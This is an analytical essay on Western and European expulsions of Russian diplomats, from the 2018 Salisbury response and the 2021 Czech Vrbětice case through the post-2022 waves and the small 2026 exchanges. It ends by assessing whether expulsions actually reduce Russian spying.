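European governments gave Britain only lukewarm support over Litvinenko's murder, according to The Economist's *Britain pulls off a diplomatic coup against Russia at the EU*. Britain had waited for the police to build a case before responding. In 2018 it blamed Russia within eight days and quickly began sharing its evidence.

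Britain gave close allies material that it normally shares only with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to *Salisbury nerve agent attack* (Sengupta, 2018), the material included Porton Down's conclusions and an explanation of how its scientists reached them. Sedwill took it to the European Union and NATO himself. British officials made sure that policymakers as well as security chiefs saw it, presumably because politicians would have to approve any expulsions. France gave Britain technical help and reached the same conclusion, so the case did not depend on Britain's assessment alone.

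The evidence did not persuade everyone at once. On 19 March the EU's foreign ministers said only that they took the British assessment "extremely seriously", and Greece and some others asked for more proof. At a summit in Brussels three days later, May agreed a firm statement with the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. All 28 EU leaders then endorsed the British view that Russia was very probably responsible and that no other explanation was plausible. The Economist reports that Greece and Cyprus agreed partly because the EU promised to be tough on Turkey, which had sent naval vessels into disputed waters and arrested two Greek soldiers. Neither Greece nor Cyprus went on to expel anyone, as the statement did not commit them to act.

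The next morning Macron suggested that the leaders go home and consider expulsions. "Let's do it on Monday at 3 p.m.," he said, according to an official quoted in *How an Outraged Europe Agreed to a Hard Line on Putin* (2018), a *New York Times* article reposted by Equipo Nizkor. On Monday 26 March the EU ambassadors compared their countries' plans, and the announcements followed within hours.

The use of a nerve agent probably mattered as much as British diplomacy. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans such weapons, and European leaders regarded the attack as the first of its kind on the continent since the Second World War. Joshi (2018) adds in *How Vladimir Putin's arrogance handed Theresa May a diplomatic coup* that Russia had already exhausted many governments' patience. Germany also cited an intrusion into its government network, and Australia cited the 2014 shooting down of a Malaysian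 airliner over Ukraine. The attack gave these governments an occasion to act on older complaints, as Robert Hanssen's arrest had done for President Bush in 2001.

### Who expelled how many

Most of Russia's replies came on 30 March, and the last came on 13 April.

| Expelled by | Russians expelled | Russia's reply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60, and the Seattle consulate closed | 60, and the St Petersburg consulate closed |
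| Britain | 23 | 23, then a cut of 27 more; St Petersburg consulate and British Council closed |
| Ukraine | 13 | 13 |
| NATO | 7, with 3 pending applications refused | No matching expulsion |
| Canada, France, Germany, Poland | 4 each | 4 each |
| Czech Republic, Lithuania, Moldova | 3 each | 3 each |
| Albania, Australia, Denmark, Italy, Netherlands, Spain | 2 each | 2 each |
| Belgium, Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Georgia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Romania, Sweden | 1 each | 1 each |

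These expulsions add up to 153. Ukrinform's *Russians leave English style* gives 151, but leaves out Montenegro and Georgia. Armenpress' *Number of expelled Russian diplomats exceeds 150 globally* repeats a count of 152 that the Russian agency Interfax made the day before Georgia acted. Riegert gives 14 for Ukraine, one more than other accounts. Ukrinform also says NATO limited the Russian mission to ten people, apparently confusing the cut of ten with the new limit of 20.

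The United States expelled 60 Russians, more than all the EU members together, which expelled 58, including Britain's 23. Of the 60, 48 worked in Washington and 12 in New York. Sedwill said that the US government had already been considering similar measures over Russian interference in the 2016 election, which helps explain why it expelled far more people than Britain, where the attack took place.

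### Why some governments expelled one official or nobody

Nine EU members expelled no Russian diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning. The Moscow Times' *Austria Reports U.K. Pressure to Expel Russian Diplomats* (2018) counts only five, probably because it treats Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia, which recalled their ambassadors for consultations, as having joined the response.

Luxembourg and Malta had the most practical reason for not expelling anyone. Luxembourg had only two diplomats in Moscow, so a matching Russian expulsion would have removed half of them, and a slightly harsher response would have closed the embassy. Portugal wanted a joint measure by the whole EU. Slovenia preferred to wait for the official investigation to finish, and Slovakia said its next steps would depend on how Russia behaved.

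Other governments seem to have been protecting their relations with Moscow. Austria's foreign minister, Karin Kneissl, said the British ambassador had formally asked her twice to act, but Austria wanted to keep channels open. She denied that fear of Russian retaliation had played an important part. Her government included the Freedom Party, which had a cooperation agreement with Vladimir Putin's party, United Russia. Bulgaria said it had to stay neutral while it held the EU's rotating presidency, although its prime minister, Boyko Borisov, complained of "high likelihood, but no evidence". Turkey, a NATO member, expelled nobody.

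New Zealand was in the group with which Britain routinely shares its most secret intelligence, so it probably had the evidence. Its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, said that officials had looked for undeclared Russian intelligence officers in the country and found none, and that New Zealand would have expelled any they found.

Thirteen governments expelled one person each. For many of the smaller countries, even this was a large step. Ian Bond, a former British diplomat in Moscow, told the *New York Times* that many of them had not expelled any Russian diplomats since the Cold War. Hungary could support Britain with one expulsion while keeping its warm relations with Putin. Politicians in several countries opposed the expulsions, including the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, and Matteo Salvini, leader of Italy's League party.

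### What coordination changes

A joint expulsion spreads the retaliation across many countries. Apart from Britain and the United States, 27 countries lost 63 diplomats in total, an average of just over two each. If Britain had been able to expel 153 Russians on its own, an equal response from Russia would have crippled the British embassy in Moscow.

Russia also had to answer 28 more governments within days. Harsher retaliation against all of them would have worsened 28 relationships at once, so Russia had some reason to expel only as many diplomats as each government had. It did so in every case except Britain's. But this is weak evidence that coordination restrained Moscow, because it had also matched Britain's number on 17 March, when Britain was acting alone.

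Joshi argues that expulsions across many capitals also make it harder for Moscow to compensate for losses in London. Intelligence services often recruit people in third countries, where it can be easier than in the target's own. A Russian officer would find it easier to approach a Briton in Cyprus or Malta, he writes, because the local security services are weaker and more tolerant of Russian activity. However, neither country expelled anyone. Joshi also expected the allies to share more names of suspected officers, which would make it harder for Russia to post expelled officers elsewhere, as the Soviet Union had done during the Cold War.

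Countries as far away as Australia and Canada joined Britain in expelling Russian diplomats because, in their view, the Salisbury attack had not only harmed Britain but broken a rule they wanted kept everywhere. May made this argument in her *PM Commons statement on National Security and Russia* (2018), where she called the attack a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention and of the United Nations Charter. The argument would have been hard to make over ordinary espionage, since most of the governments involved also spy.

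One drawback of coordination is that no government can easily change a joint plan. The day before the announcements, a fire in a shopping centre in Kemerovo, Siberia, killed dozens of people. EU diplomats admitted to Riegert that the timing was unfortunate but said that nobody could stop the process once it had begun. Donald Tusk, the president of the European Council, offered condolences in Russian during his announcement.

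### Punishing people who had not carried out the attack

British police later accused two GRU officers of the Salisbury attack. The men had travelled to Britain under false names and claimed to have been tourists. They held no embassy posts, so expelling diplomats could not remove them. Russian officials expelled from Dublin or Canberra were even less likely to have been involved than those expelled from London.

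Sedwill answered that the covert network in Britain had enabled the attack. Joshi cites a former British intelligence official who wrote that officers in embassies can support assassinations. The official gave the example of Qatar, which arrested a GRU officer after a car bomb killed a Chechen separatist in 2004. This argument may justify Britain's expulsions, although the government published no evidence that any of the 23 had helped the attackers. It does not justify expulsions by other countries unless the people they expelled were doing harm there.

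Most of the allies said they were expelling intelligence officers, according to MPR News' *Diplomats ousted* (2018). If so, each host had its own reason to remove them, separate from Salisbury. In *Tanaiste Simon Coveney on national response to Salisbury nerve agent attack*, the Irish government said only that it had ended one diplomat's accreditation after an assessment by its security services, and did not accuse the person of anything. Ardern had refused to expel anybody on that basis.

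Jürgen Trittin, a foreign policy spokesman for Germany's Greens, objected that expulsions would not change Russian behaviour and said that Putin was "just laughing". Sedwill also doubted that they would stop Russia, though he thought them a useful start. Their doubts gained some support in April, when four Russian intelligence officers travelled to The Hague on diplomatic passports and tried to hack the international organisation that was testing the Salisbury samples. The EU did not act against the two suspects until January 2019, when it froze their assets and those of the GRU's chief and deputy chief, and banned all four from travelling to its member states.

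### The Czech response to Vrbětice

In 2014 an explosion at an ammunition depot in Vrbětice, in the Czech Republic, killed two people. More than six years later, the Czech security services concluded that the GRU was responsible. The suspects included the two men accused of the Salisbury attack. Judging which state carried out an operation is called attribution.

On 17 April 2021 the Czech government expelled 18 Russian embassy employees whom it had identified as SVR or GRU officers. Two days later Russia expelled 20 Czechs, according to Code and Dagger's *In Europe, Overlapping Russian Spy Scandals Spark Dizzying Diplomatic Tit-for-Tat*. The Russian embassy was much larger than the Czech one. CSIS reports that Russia still had 94 staff in Prague after the first expulsion, while the loss of 20 people effectively paralysed the Czech embassy in Moscow.

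The Czech government asked Russia to let some of the 20 stay, and Russia refused. On 22 April Prague therefore used its power to limit the size of a mission, announcing that the Russian embassy could be no larger than the Czech one in Moscow. More than 60 Russian employees had to leave by the end of May.

The two Czech orders together removed at least 78 people, about 70 per cent of Russia's staff in Prague. Russia imposed a similar limit in return. According to the Russian agency TASS, about 35 more Russian diplomats and 16 more Czech ones had to go home because of the limits, not counting dozens of technical staff.

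Parity had hurt the United States in 1986 and 2017 because its missions in Russia depended on local staff, but it helped the Czechs in 2021 because Russia's embassy in Prague was much larger than theirs in Moscow. John Sipher, a former CIA officer who had served in Moscow, told Code and Dagger that the Czechs had probably come out ahead, because Russia used Prague as a base for spying on other European countries, while the Czech embassy in Moscow was less valuable. The limit also prevented Russia from sending replacements.

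### Why the Czechs received less support

On 20 April Jan Hamáček, the Czech interior minister, called for collective expulsions by EU and NATO countries. Slovakia expelled three Russians, Lithuania two, and Estonia, Latvia and Romania one each. CSIS counts seven because it leaves out Latvia. Russia matched the Slovak and Baltic expulsions on 28 April.

Britain's partners expelled 130 Russians in 2018, more than five for each one Britain expelled. In 2021, the Czech Republic's allies expelled fewer than half as many as Prague did in its first order. Harm cannot explain the difference, since two people had died at Vrbětice and nobody had yet died from the Salisbury poisoning when Britain's partners acted.

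Timing probably explains part of the difference. Britain accused Russia within days of the attack, while the danger was still fresh. It then expelled Russian diplomats and spent nearly two weeks gathering support before its allies did the same. The Czechs were responding to an old explosion, and Hamáček made his appeal three days after the first expulsions, with no summit in between where leaders could press each other to act. The United States and Poland had also just expelled Russians over other matters, and Moscow had responded to both.

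The type of attack also mattered. Blowing up an arms depot in another country is a grave violation of its sovereignty, but no treaty against it is comparable to the ban on chemical weapons. The five countries that helped were all former Soviet republics or former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, so they may have felt more threatened by the Czech case than governments further west did.

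With less help from allies, the Czechs relied on measures that only they could take. Besides reducing the size of the Russian embassy, ministers spoke of excluding Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, from bidding for a $9.3 billion reactor. In May Russia declared the Czech Republic an "unfriendly country" along with the United States.

Some of the governments that had refused to help Britain later expelled Russians over other cases. Greece expelled two within months for allegedly trying to bribe officials and block an agreement with its northern neighbour. Bulgaria expelled nine between 2018 and mid-2021, mostly for alleged espionage. Slovakia, under a new government, expelled three in 2020 over a murder in Berlin and three more in 2021 in support of the Czechs. These governments had grown used to expelling Russians by the time Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set off a much larger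 wave of expulsions.

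## Europe's expulsions since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By early April, governments supporting Ukraine had expelled more than 400 Russian officials, over two and a half times as many as after the Salisbury poisoning. The total had passed 700 by late 2023. After that, most European governments had few obvious candidates left to expel, and they turned to closing consulates, refusing visas and restricting travel. By 2026 they and Moscow were again expelling one or two people at a time.

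### More than 400 officials in six weeks

The United States acted first, expelling 12 members of Russia's mission to the United Nations on 28 February for spying, according to Axios' *U.S. and Europe crack down on Russian spies*. Poland, Bulgaria and the three Baltic states followed in late March. In early April, images of atrocities in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian troops had occupied, prompted much larger expulsions in Western Europe.

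| Expelled by | After Salisbury, 2018 | February to April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 4 | 45 |
| France | 4 | 41 |
| Germany | 4 | 40 |
| Italy | 2 | 30 |
| European Union, from the Russian mission in Brussels | 0 | 19 |
| Bulgaria | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 0 | 8 |
| Czech Republic | 3 | 1 |
| United States | 60 | 12 |
| Britain | 23 | 0 |

The 2022 figures come from Axios, except those for France, the European Union and Japan, which come from CSIS's spring 2022 commentary *Curtailing Russia*. Axios gives 30 for France, possibly because it counted before France had finished its expulsions. Bulgaria expelled another 70 people in June, more than any country in the table.

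Riehle and CSIS also give different totals. Riehle counts nearly 500 people expelled from 29 countries within six weeks of the invasion, by 7 April. CSIS, writing after mid-April, counted only a little over 450, so Riehle's figure looks high for that date. He counts over 200 more in the following year, for a total of more than 700 from 34 countries. By his figures, governments expelled almost half as many Russians in under two years as they had expelled Soviet officials during the whole Cold War.

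Russia usually responded within weeks. In April it expelled 45 Polish and 40 German officials, the same numbers those countries had expelled, and in May it expelled 34 French and 24 Italian officials, somewhat fewer than France and Italy had. CSIS counted more than 100 officials expelled by Russia by May, including Americans and Japanese. Canada hesitated to expel anyone because Russia was likely to expel Canadians in return. Its prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said he had to weigh the harm done by Russian diplomats in Canada against the value of having Canadians in Moscow who could report on what Russians were doing.

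### Spies, protest and solidarity

Governments had several reasons for these expulsions and seldom distinguished between them. CSIS says that most of the people expelled were suspected intelligence officers and that removing them would make it harder for Russia to retaliate against Western sanctions and arms deliveries. Britain had expelled people in response to the Salisbury attack, whereas in 2022 governments wanted to remove officers before Russia could use them.

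The expulsions were also a protest. The European Union expelled 19 Russians over atrocities in Ukraine, and the Japanese government said Moscow had to answer for "war crimes". A third aim was to show Moscow, by acting together, that Europe was united. CSIS therefore worried about the exceptions, particularly Hungary, which took no part and was beginning to resist further sanctions.

There is good evidence that espionage affected who had to leave. Britain, one of Ukraine's strongest supporters, did not take part, though it surely would have if the expulsions had been only a protest. CSIS explains that Britain had already expelled many Russians in earlier years. Riehle suggests that it may also have wanted to keep watching officers it knew about and to protect its own intelligence work in Russia. The Czech Republic expelled only one person in those weeks, having removed most of Russia's embassy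 staff the year before. Both cases suggest that the number of suspected officers still in a country limited how many it expelled.

Richard Moore, then head of MI6, said in July 2022 that more than 400 of the Russians expelled from Europe were intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, which would be most of those expelled. MI6 was hardly a neutral source, however, and governments published few cases that outsiders could check.

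Espionage explains the timing and the numbers less well. Before the Bucha images appeared, Germany had presumably suspected many of the 40 Russians it later expelled, but had let them stay. Poland, France and Germany each expelled about ten times as many people as in 2018, and Russian spying there is unlikely to have grown tenfold in four years. French investigators had built a case against six of the 41 people France expelled, but the government gave no comparable account of the other 35.

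These expulsions were therefore a response to espionage only in a loose sense. Security services probably supplied most of the names, but when governments acted and how many of the names they used depended on the war. Article 9 allows this, but using expulsions as a protest changed what they could achieve in negotiations. In April 1985 Britain had offered to keep three names secret if Moscow did not retaliate. In 2022 governments were protesting against the war, and losing embassy staff was not going to make Russia stop it, so they had no similar bargain to offer.

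Riehle also notes that the practice had changed considerably since the Cold War, when governments usually expelled people for something the Soviet Union had done in their own countries. Most of the governments that expelled Russians in 2022 were reacting to events in Ukraine.

### Consulates and ceilings

Governments also tried to limit the number of posts available, because an expelled officer can be replaced. CSIS predicted in 2022 that European countries would be unlikely to accept replacements for the people they had expelled. Refusals rarely make news, but Austria's record supports this prediction. Austria has expelled 18 Russian diplomats since 2020 but has refused entry or accreditation to Russian diplomats about 70 times since the spring of 2022, according to 5min.at's *Russland droht Österreich*, which cites the Austrian foreign ministry.

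Germany and Russia limited each other's official presence in 2023. Russia capped the number of German state employees in the country at 350, including diplomats as well as teachers and staff of the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural organisation, which forced hundreds of people to leave. Germany replied by telling Russia to close four of its five consulates, which left each country with an embassy and one consulate in the other. Each government defined equality in a way that put most of the burden on the other, as Washington and Moscow had done in 2017.

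Russia's remaining consulate in Germany seems to have closed three years later. Rhein-Zeitung's *Russischer Sonderflug zur Ausreise von Konsulatsmitarbeitern* (September 2026) reported that the staff of the Russian consulate general had to leave Germany by that Friday. A special Russian flight came to collect them, although European sanctions normally bar Russian-registered aircraft from the European Union.

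Poland closed Russia's consulates one at a time and linked each closure to suspected sabotage. It closed Poznań in 2024, Kraków in 2025 after an investigation into a fire that had destroyed a Warsaw shopping centre, and Gdańsk later in 2025 after an explosion on a railway line. Russia closed one Polish consulate in reply each time, first in St Petersburg, then in Kaliningrad and then in Irkutsk, so the two governments were matching closures as they had earlier matched expulsions.

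### Limits on travel inside the European Union

Most European Union countries have no routine checks at their shared borders, so a Russian intelligence officer posted as a diplomat in one capital could drive to another country to meet an agent. An expulsion by one government was therefore less useful if its neighbours let Russian officers stay. Austrian security officials say that Russia uses their country as a base for spying elsewhere in Europe, according to Heute's *Russland droht Österreich mit "schmerzhafter" Rache*.

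The European Union's nineteenth package of sanctions, adopted in October 2025, requires Russian diplomats and consular staff to give notice before they travel to or through a member state other than their host. A member state may also require the diplomats and staff to ask permission. The Czech government had campaigned for such a rule, which took effect in January 2026.

The Vienna Convention does little to prevent this. It requires a host to let diplomats move freely on its own territory, apart from zones closed for national security, but it gives a diplomat posted to Vienna no general right to visit Warsaw. The rule's practical effect is harder to judge. An officer who plans to meet an agent abroad may not give notice, and without border checks the other government may never know. But if its police find him, they now have a clear breach to act on.

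Russia requires most British diplomats in the country to give notice of any plan to travel more than 120 kilometres, according to Reuters' *Russia expels British diplomat for alleged economic espionage* (2026).

### The small exchanges of 2026

By November 2026, Ukraine's foreign intelligence service was saying that European states had expelled more than 700 Russian officials since the invasion, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Riehle had given almost the same figure three years earlier. The Ukrainian figure may be out of date, but the similarity also suggests that expulsions had become much smaller. In the 2026 cases below, European governments removed a total of 14 Russians, about a third of the number Germany expelled at once in April 2022.

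| 2026 | First step | Stated ground | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Russia expels one Briton | Spying | Britain removes one Russian in February |
| March | Russia expels one Briton | Economic spying | Britain expels one Russian in April |
| May | Austria expels three Russians | Spying with antennas | Russia still promising a reply in August |
| July | Italy expels two Russians | Spying | Russia expels two Italians eleven days later |
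| July | Romania expels one Russian | Drones in its airspace | Russia expels one Romanian in August |
| October | Austria expels four Russians | Spying | Russia threatens a "painful" reply |
| November | Cyprus expels two Russians | Suspected spying | Russia denies that it happened |

Italy's case was the most traditional. Police had arrested two people on charges of passing classified information to a Russian agent, and prosecutors said the main suspect was a former officer of the Carabinieri, one of Italy's police forces. On 9 July Italy expelled two Russian military attachés, with three days to leave. On 20 July Russia expelled an assistant defence attaché and another attaché from the Italian embassy, also with three days' notice, and called this a "reciprocal measure", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia expels two Italian diplomats, country's foreign ministry says*. Antonio Tajani,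 the Italian foreign minister, complained that Russia had acted "without reason", although Moscow had said it was responding to Italy's expulsions.

After shooting down three drones that entered its airspace between 24 and 26 July, Romania showed the Russian ambassador fragments that it said were Russian. It then expelled one member of his embassy and recalled its own ambassador from Moscow for consultations, Eruygur (2026) reported for the Turkish agency Anadolu. The expulsion was not a response to spying, and Romania did not claim that the embassy employee had anything to do with the drones. Expelling him was a stronger protest than a diplomatic note and carried much less risk than a military response. Russia denied the accusation and expelled one Romanian a month later.

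### A reply that looks like a new spy case

Russia started both of the year's exchanges with Britain by accusing a British diplomat of spying. According to the Associated Press (2026), Britain called the January accusation "baseless" and revoked one Russian diplomat's accreditation in February, which left the two countries even. On 30 March the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, accused a second secretary at the British embassy of "intelligence and subversive activities" and gave him two weeks to leave.

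He was accused mainly of seeking sensitive information in informal meetings with Russian economists. Reuters reported that state television showed footage of what it said were these meetings in Moscow restaurants, and of the diplomat skiing beside what it called a special defence ministry building. A British spokesperson called the claims "complete nonsense".

An outsider cannot tell from this evidence whether the accusation is true. Britain would probably deny it even if it were. But an ordinary embassy economist would also hold meetings like these, so a similar accusation could easily be made against almost any diplomat. In the Italian case, by contrast, prosecutors had charged two people, and a court could test the evidence against them.

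The March expulsion may have been a delayed reply to Britain's step in February, though nobody has shown that it was. Moscow would have had a reason to present a reply as a new case. Announcing retaliation for Britain's reply would have openly started another round of the same dispute, whereas accusing a diplomat of a new offence let Moscow claim that Britain had started a new one. Britain then had to choose between not responding to an accusation it considered unfounded and expelling another Russian, which would give Moscow a further grievance.

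In April, Britain responded by expelling one Russian diplomat, which it called a "reciprocal action" against the expulsion of its own official and the smear campaign that followed (Associated Press, 2026). The AP reported no accusation of spying against the Russian. Russia started each exchange, though each ended with equal numbers expelled.

A public spy case can also harm an embassy beyond the loss of one person. The FSB advised Russians not to meet British diplomats at all and warned that they risked criminal charges, which gives people a reason not to talk to the expelled diplomat's successor. According to state television, the expelled diplomat was the 16th from Britain in two years. In March 2025 Moscow had expelled two at once on accusations that Britain also rejected.

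### Austria waits for a reply

Austria had more Russians left to expel than most countries because Russia has kept a large staff in Vienna, which hosts several United Nations agencies and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The exiled Russian news outlet Agentstvo counted 117 diplomats and found that at least 21 had possible links to intelligence services, although 5min.at notes that some of this evidence was circumstantial, such as a registered address or a former job. Austrian law punishes foreign spying only when it targets Austrian interests, so someone who helps an intelligence officer spy on an international organisation in Vienna may have committed no crime. This makes expulsion more important there than in countries with stricter laws. The government is working on a change to the law.

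In May 2026 Austria expelled three Russian embassy employees over antennas on Russian diplomatic buildings. The Austrian broadcaster ORF reported that Russia could use the antennas to intercept satellite internet traffic from international organisations, according to ABC News' *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats linked to espionage, official says* (2026). The expulsions could not by themselves remove the equipment, because Austrian police may not enter the buildings without Russian consent. In August Dmitry Lyubinsky, a Russian deputy foreign minister who had been ambassador in Vienna until 2025, was still promising a response, telling RIA Novosti that Vienna would get what it deserved.

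The October expulsions began when Proekt, another exiled Russian outlet, published leaked data on links between Russian diplomats in Europe and the intelligence services. In August the Austrian defence ministry emailed soldiers and reservists a list of 21 people and asked them to report any contact. Several did, and investigators found firmer grounds to suspect three of the 21, according to the magazine *profil*, as 5min.at reports. On 23 October Austria expelled those three, who worked at the embassy, and a member of the Russian delegation to the OSCE. Expelling only three of the 21 suggests that Austria chose people it had a case against, unlike many governments in 2022.

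Four days later Austria's foreign ministry confirmed that Russia was expelling Elisabeth Mindlberger, who represented Austrian business in Moscow. trend's *Russland weist Österreichs Wirtschaftsdelegierte aus* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Moscow had made the decision more than two weeks earlier, before the Austrian order, so the expulsion may not have been the reply it appeared to be. Vindobona's *Russia Expels Austrian Business Delegates* attributes the expulsion to a visa dispute. Russia had let Mindlberger take up her post a year late, on condition that Austria admit a Russian trade delegate, and Austria had not done so.

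Some Austrian media reported that Russia had matched Austria's expulsion of four Russians. Krone's *Russland droht Wien mit „schmerzhafter“ Vergeltung* says that Russia expelled four Austrian trade delegates on 28 October, and 5min.at repeats the claim. This is probably a mistake, perhaps from confusing the single delegate with the four Russians. The foreign ministry confirmed the expulsion of only one person, and Lyubinsky was still speaking of a future response in November. APA's *Russland droht Wien mit Vergeltung wegen Ausweisungen* (2026) reports his promise that it would be proportionate but "inevitably painful" for Vienna. It could be both, since Austria probably has far fewer than 117 diplomats in Moscow and would lose a larger share of them if Russia expelled four. No such reply had become public by late November.

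### Cyprus and the denied expulsion

In mid-November Cyprus made two Russian diplomats leave without announcing it. The television channel ANT1 broke the story, and two Cypriot officials confirmed it anonymously to Politico. 24 Chasa reported that the diplomats had collected intelligence while Cyprus held the European Union's rotating presidency in the first half of the year, and had been in contact with Cypriots who had access to confidential information. They were also reportedly looking for information on technology that sanctions bar from export to Russia, much as Soviet officers in France had sought Western technology before 1983.

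The government did not publish names, but embassy staff lists can help identify expelled diplomats. The Insider's *Cyprus expels two Russian diplomats suspected of espionage* (2026) found that two attachés were missing from the Russian embassy's November list. According to AzerNEWS's summary of The Insider's findings, *Cyprus reportedly expels two Russian diplomats over suspected espionage*, the list had shrunk from 36 people to 34, and one of the missing men had previously served in two GRU units. Two diplomats might also leave in the same month because their postings had ended, so the list alone would prove little, but together with the officials' confirmation it is fairly strong evidence.

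Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that the reports were untrue, according to the Russian news service NSN. She may have denied them out of embarrassment, but the denial also spared Moscow from having to respond in public, since it had acknowledged no expulsions to match. Russia could still quietly remove two Cypriots, or refuse visas to their successors, without either government having to admit to an exchange.

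## Whether expulsions reduce spying

An expulsion could count as a success if the other state has fewer intelligence officers in the country, if those officers run fewer agents, if less secret information leaks, or if the other government changes its policy on spying. Governments usually offer evidence only about the number of officers, which is a weak guide to the other three because a service that loses half its officers may keep its most valuable agent.

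Riehle divides the threat from a foreign service into intent, capability and opportunity. Expulsion mainly reduces opportunity, since the expelled officers can no longer meet their sources or use listening equipment in the embassy. It does not change intent, and it affects capability only if a novice replaces an experienced officer. Once the sending state has replaced the officers, the host's security service has to identify the spies again. If Riehle is right, an expulsion gains time, and its value depends on how long the disruption lasts and what the foreign service does meanwhile.

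### Britain after 1971

Britain's removal of 105 Soviet officials had the longest effect that historians have described. Andrew writes that for several years Moscow left most of its agents in Britain inactive and asked the intelligence services of Cuba and other Soviet bloc countries to help fill the gap. According to Riehle, the former KGB general Oleg Kalugin wrote in his memoirs that Oleg Lyalin's defection had dealt KGB work a crippling blow, through both the expulsions and what Lyalin revealed. Kalugin had no reason to flatter MI5, but he does not separate the effect of the expulsions from that of the defection.

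The expulsions did not affect Geoffrey Prime, who was probably the KGB's most important British agent of the 1970s. Prime worked until 1977 at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications. The KGB had recruited him in Berlin and met him only outside Britain, so he did not depend on anyone in its London residency. Moscow may therefore have lost contact with most of its agents in Britain while losing a much smaller share of the British secrets it was receiving.

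An agent who volunteers does not need an officer to recruit him. At Easter 1983 Michael Bettaney, a disaffected MI5 officer, put an envelope through the letter box of Arkadi Guk, the KGB resident in London. The envelope contained MI5's case for expelling three Soviet officers the month before and explained how MI5 had detected each of them. Guk suspected a trick and did not respond, and information from Oleg Gordievsky led to Bettaney's arrest. The residency, though smaller, had still received an offer from inside MI5, and it missed the chance because Guk misjudged the offer.

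Andrew describes a limited recovery in Soviet spying, mainly in stealing science and technology, with far fewer successes than in the United States. Kalugin claimed that the KGB posted officers expelled from Western countries to East Berlin, from which they could travel to West Germany. An expulsion may therefore reduce spying in one country more than it reduces spying overall. Andrew writes that Moscow used its allies' intelligence services as a substitute, so the shift to deep-cover officers that Sir Burke Trend feared seems to have mattered less.

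### Washington after 1986

Riehle quotes a commentator who saw no lasting gain to American security from the expulsions of 1986. This was a forecast, made on the day Washington ordered out 55 Soviets. Gertz (1986), in *55 Soviets ousted; experts see limited spy activity effects*, identifies the commentator as Angelo Codevilla, a former staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Codevilla expected the KGB to hand cases to other officers, bring in new people and perhaps recover within three months.

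His forecast took little account of the new ceilings, under which Moscow could refill only five of the 55 posts. Edward Miller, a former head of intelligence at the FBI, gave a better reason for doubt when he pointed out that Moscow could still rely on more than 2,000 diplomats and other representatives of Soviet bloc countries in the United States.

The FBI's work became at least somewhat easier. Its director, William Webster, had written a few days earlier that the laws reducing the Soviet presence were "most welcome relief" to its work against spies, and a former agent said that the bureau would have fewer people to follow. Both claims are about the FBI's workload, and neither shows that the Soviet Union learned less.

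At least one important source, the FBI agent Robert Hanssen, continued spying after the expulsions, since a source who leaves packages in a park needs only one remaining officer to collect them.

### What the security services have claimed since 2018

Richard Moore of MI6 said in July 2022 that the year's expulsions had reduced Russia's ability to spy in Europe "by half", according to Riehle. It is unclear what he was measuring. If he meant officers, and the 400 expelled officers he counted were half of the total, Russia had about 800 intelligence officers in its European missions before the invasion. If he meant information, he needed to know how much Russia was still collecting, which a service can know only for the operations it has discovered.

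In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), McCallum said that Europe had expelled more than 600 Russian officials, over 400 of whom MI5 judged to be spies. He called the expulsions "the most significant strategic blow" to Russian intelligence in recent European history. Two years later he put the total above 750 and described "a great majority" as spies, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. The two statements are only loosely consistent, because if about 400 of the first 600 were spies, the share would be 73 per cent even if all of the next 150 were too.

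McCallum's visa figures are more informative. Between the Salisbury expulsions and November 2022, Britain refused over 100 Russian diplomatic visas on national security grounds, more than four for each of the 23 officers it had expelled. Some people may have applied more than once, but Russia was evidently trying to refill its embassy, and without the refusals the expulsions would probably have had a much shorter effect.

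The clearest measurement comes from Finland. In March 2023 Antti Pelttari, the director of its security and intelligence service, SUPO, said that the Russian intelligence station in the country had shrunk to about half its former size in a year, mainly because of expulsions and visa refusals (Richmond News, *Finland says Russia spy operations weakened in Nordic nation*, 2023). His claim is about the number of officers in a single country, which a local security service can estimate much better than the amount of information stolen.

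The war in Ukraine makes it hard to tell how much expulsions have reduced Russian spying in Europe. In March 2026, Finland's intelligence service, SUPO, said that Russian intelligence capacity in Europe had suffered "due to the war" and that resources tied to Ukraine would become available elsewhere once the war ended, according to Arab News' *Finland warns end of Ukraine war could bring more Russian spying* (2026). SUPO also credited the expulsions in that month's assessment, according to The Record's *Finnish intelligence warns of persistent cyber espionage from Russia, China*. Both causes are plausible, but if Russia moved some of its effort to Ukraine, part of the decline in Europe would have happened without any expulsions.

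SUPO does not expect the decline to last. Kivimäki (2026), a SUPO official, said in *Ajankohtaista turvallisuusympäristöstä*, a presentation on Finland's security, that Russia was preparing to restore its weakened intelligence capability and was still actively spying on Finland.

All these services were judging a policy they had supported, and SUPO had itself advised the government to refuse the visas. The services also have some interest in describing the remaining danger as large, so neither their claims of success nor their admissions that Russia has adapted are disinterested.

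### Recruits hired online

In 2024 Britain removed the last Russian military intelligence (GRU) officer in the country, according to Al Jazeera's *MI5 chief says Russia and Iran behind rise in assassination plots* (2024). Presumably this was the last one MI5 knew about. That October MI5 chief Ken McCallum nevertheless accused the GRU of a "sustained mission to generate mayhem" in Britain and Europe through arson and sabotage. He said Russia was increasingly using proxies, people who act for a state without belonging to its services. Russia and Iran hired criminals ranging from drug traffickers to petty crooks.

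A year later McCallum blamed this change on the expulsions. Because Europe had removed hundreds of spies from Russian embassies, he said, the Russian services were "picking up what they can online". They recruited people on social media, sent instructions through encrypted apps and offered payment in cryptocurrency. He cited two cases in the speech, which Hull & Humber Chamber reprinted in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025). Six Bulgarians who had worked for Russia in Britain and elsewhere in Europe received prison sentences totalling fifty years. A court convicted five men of setting fire to an East London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine.

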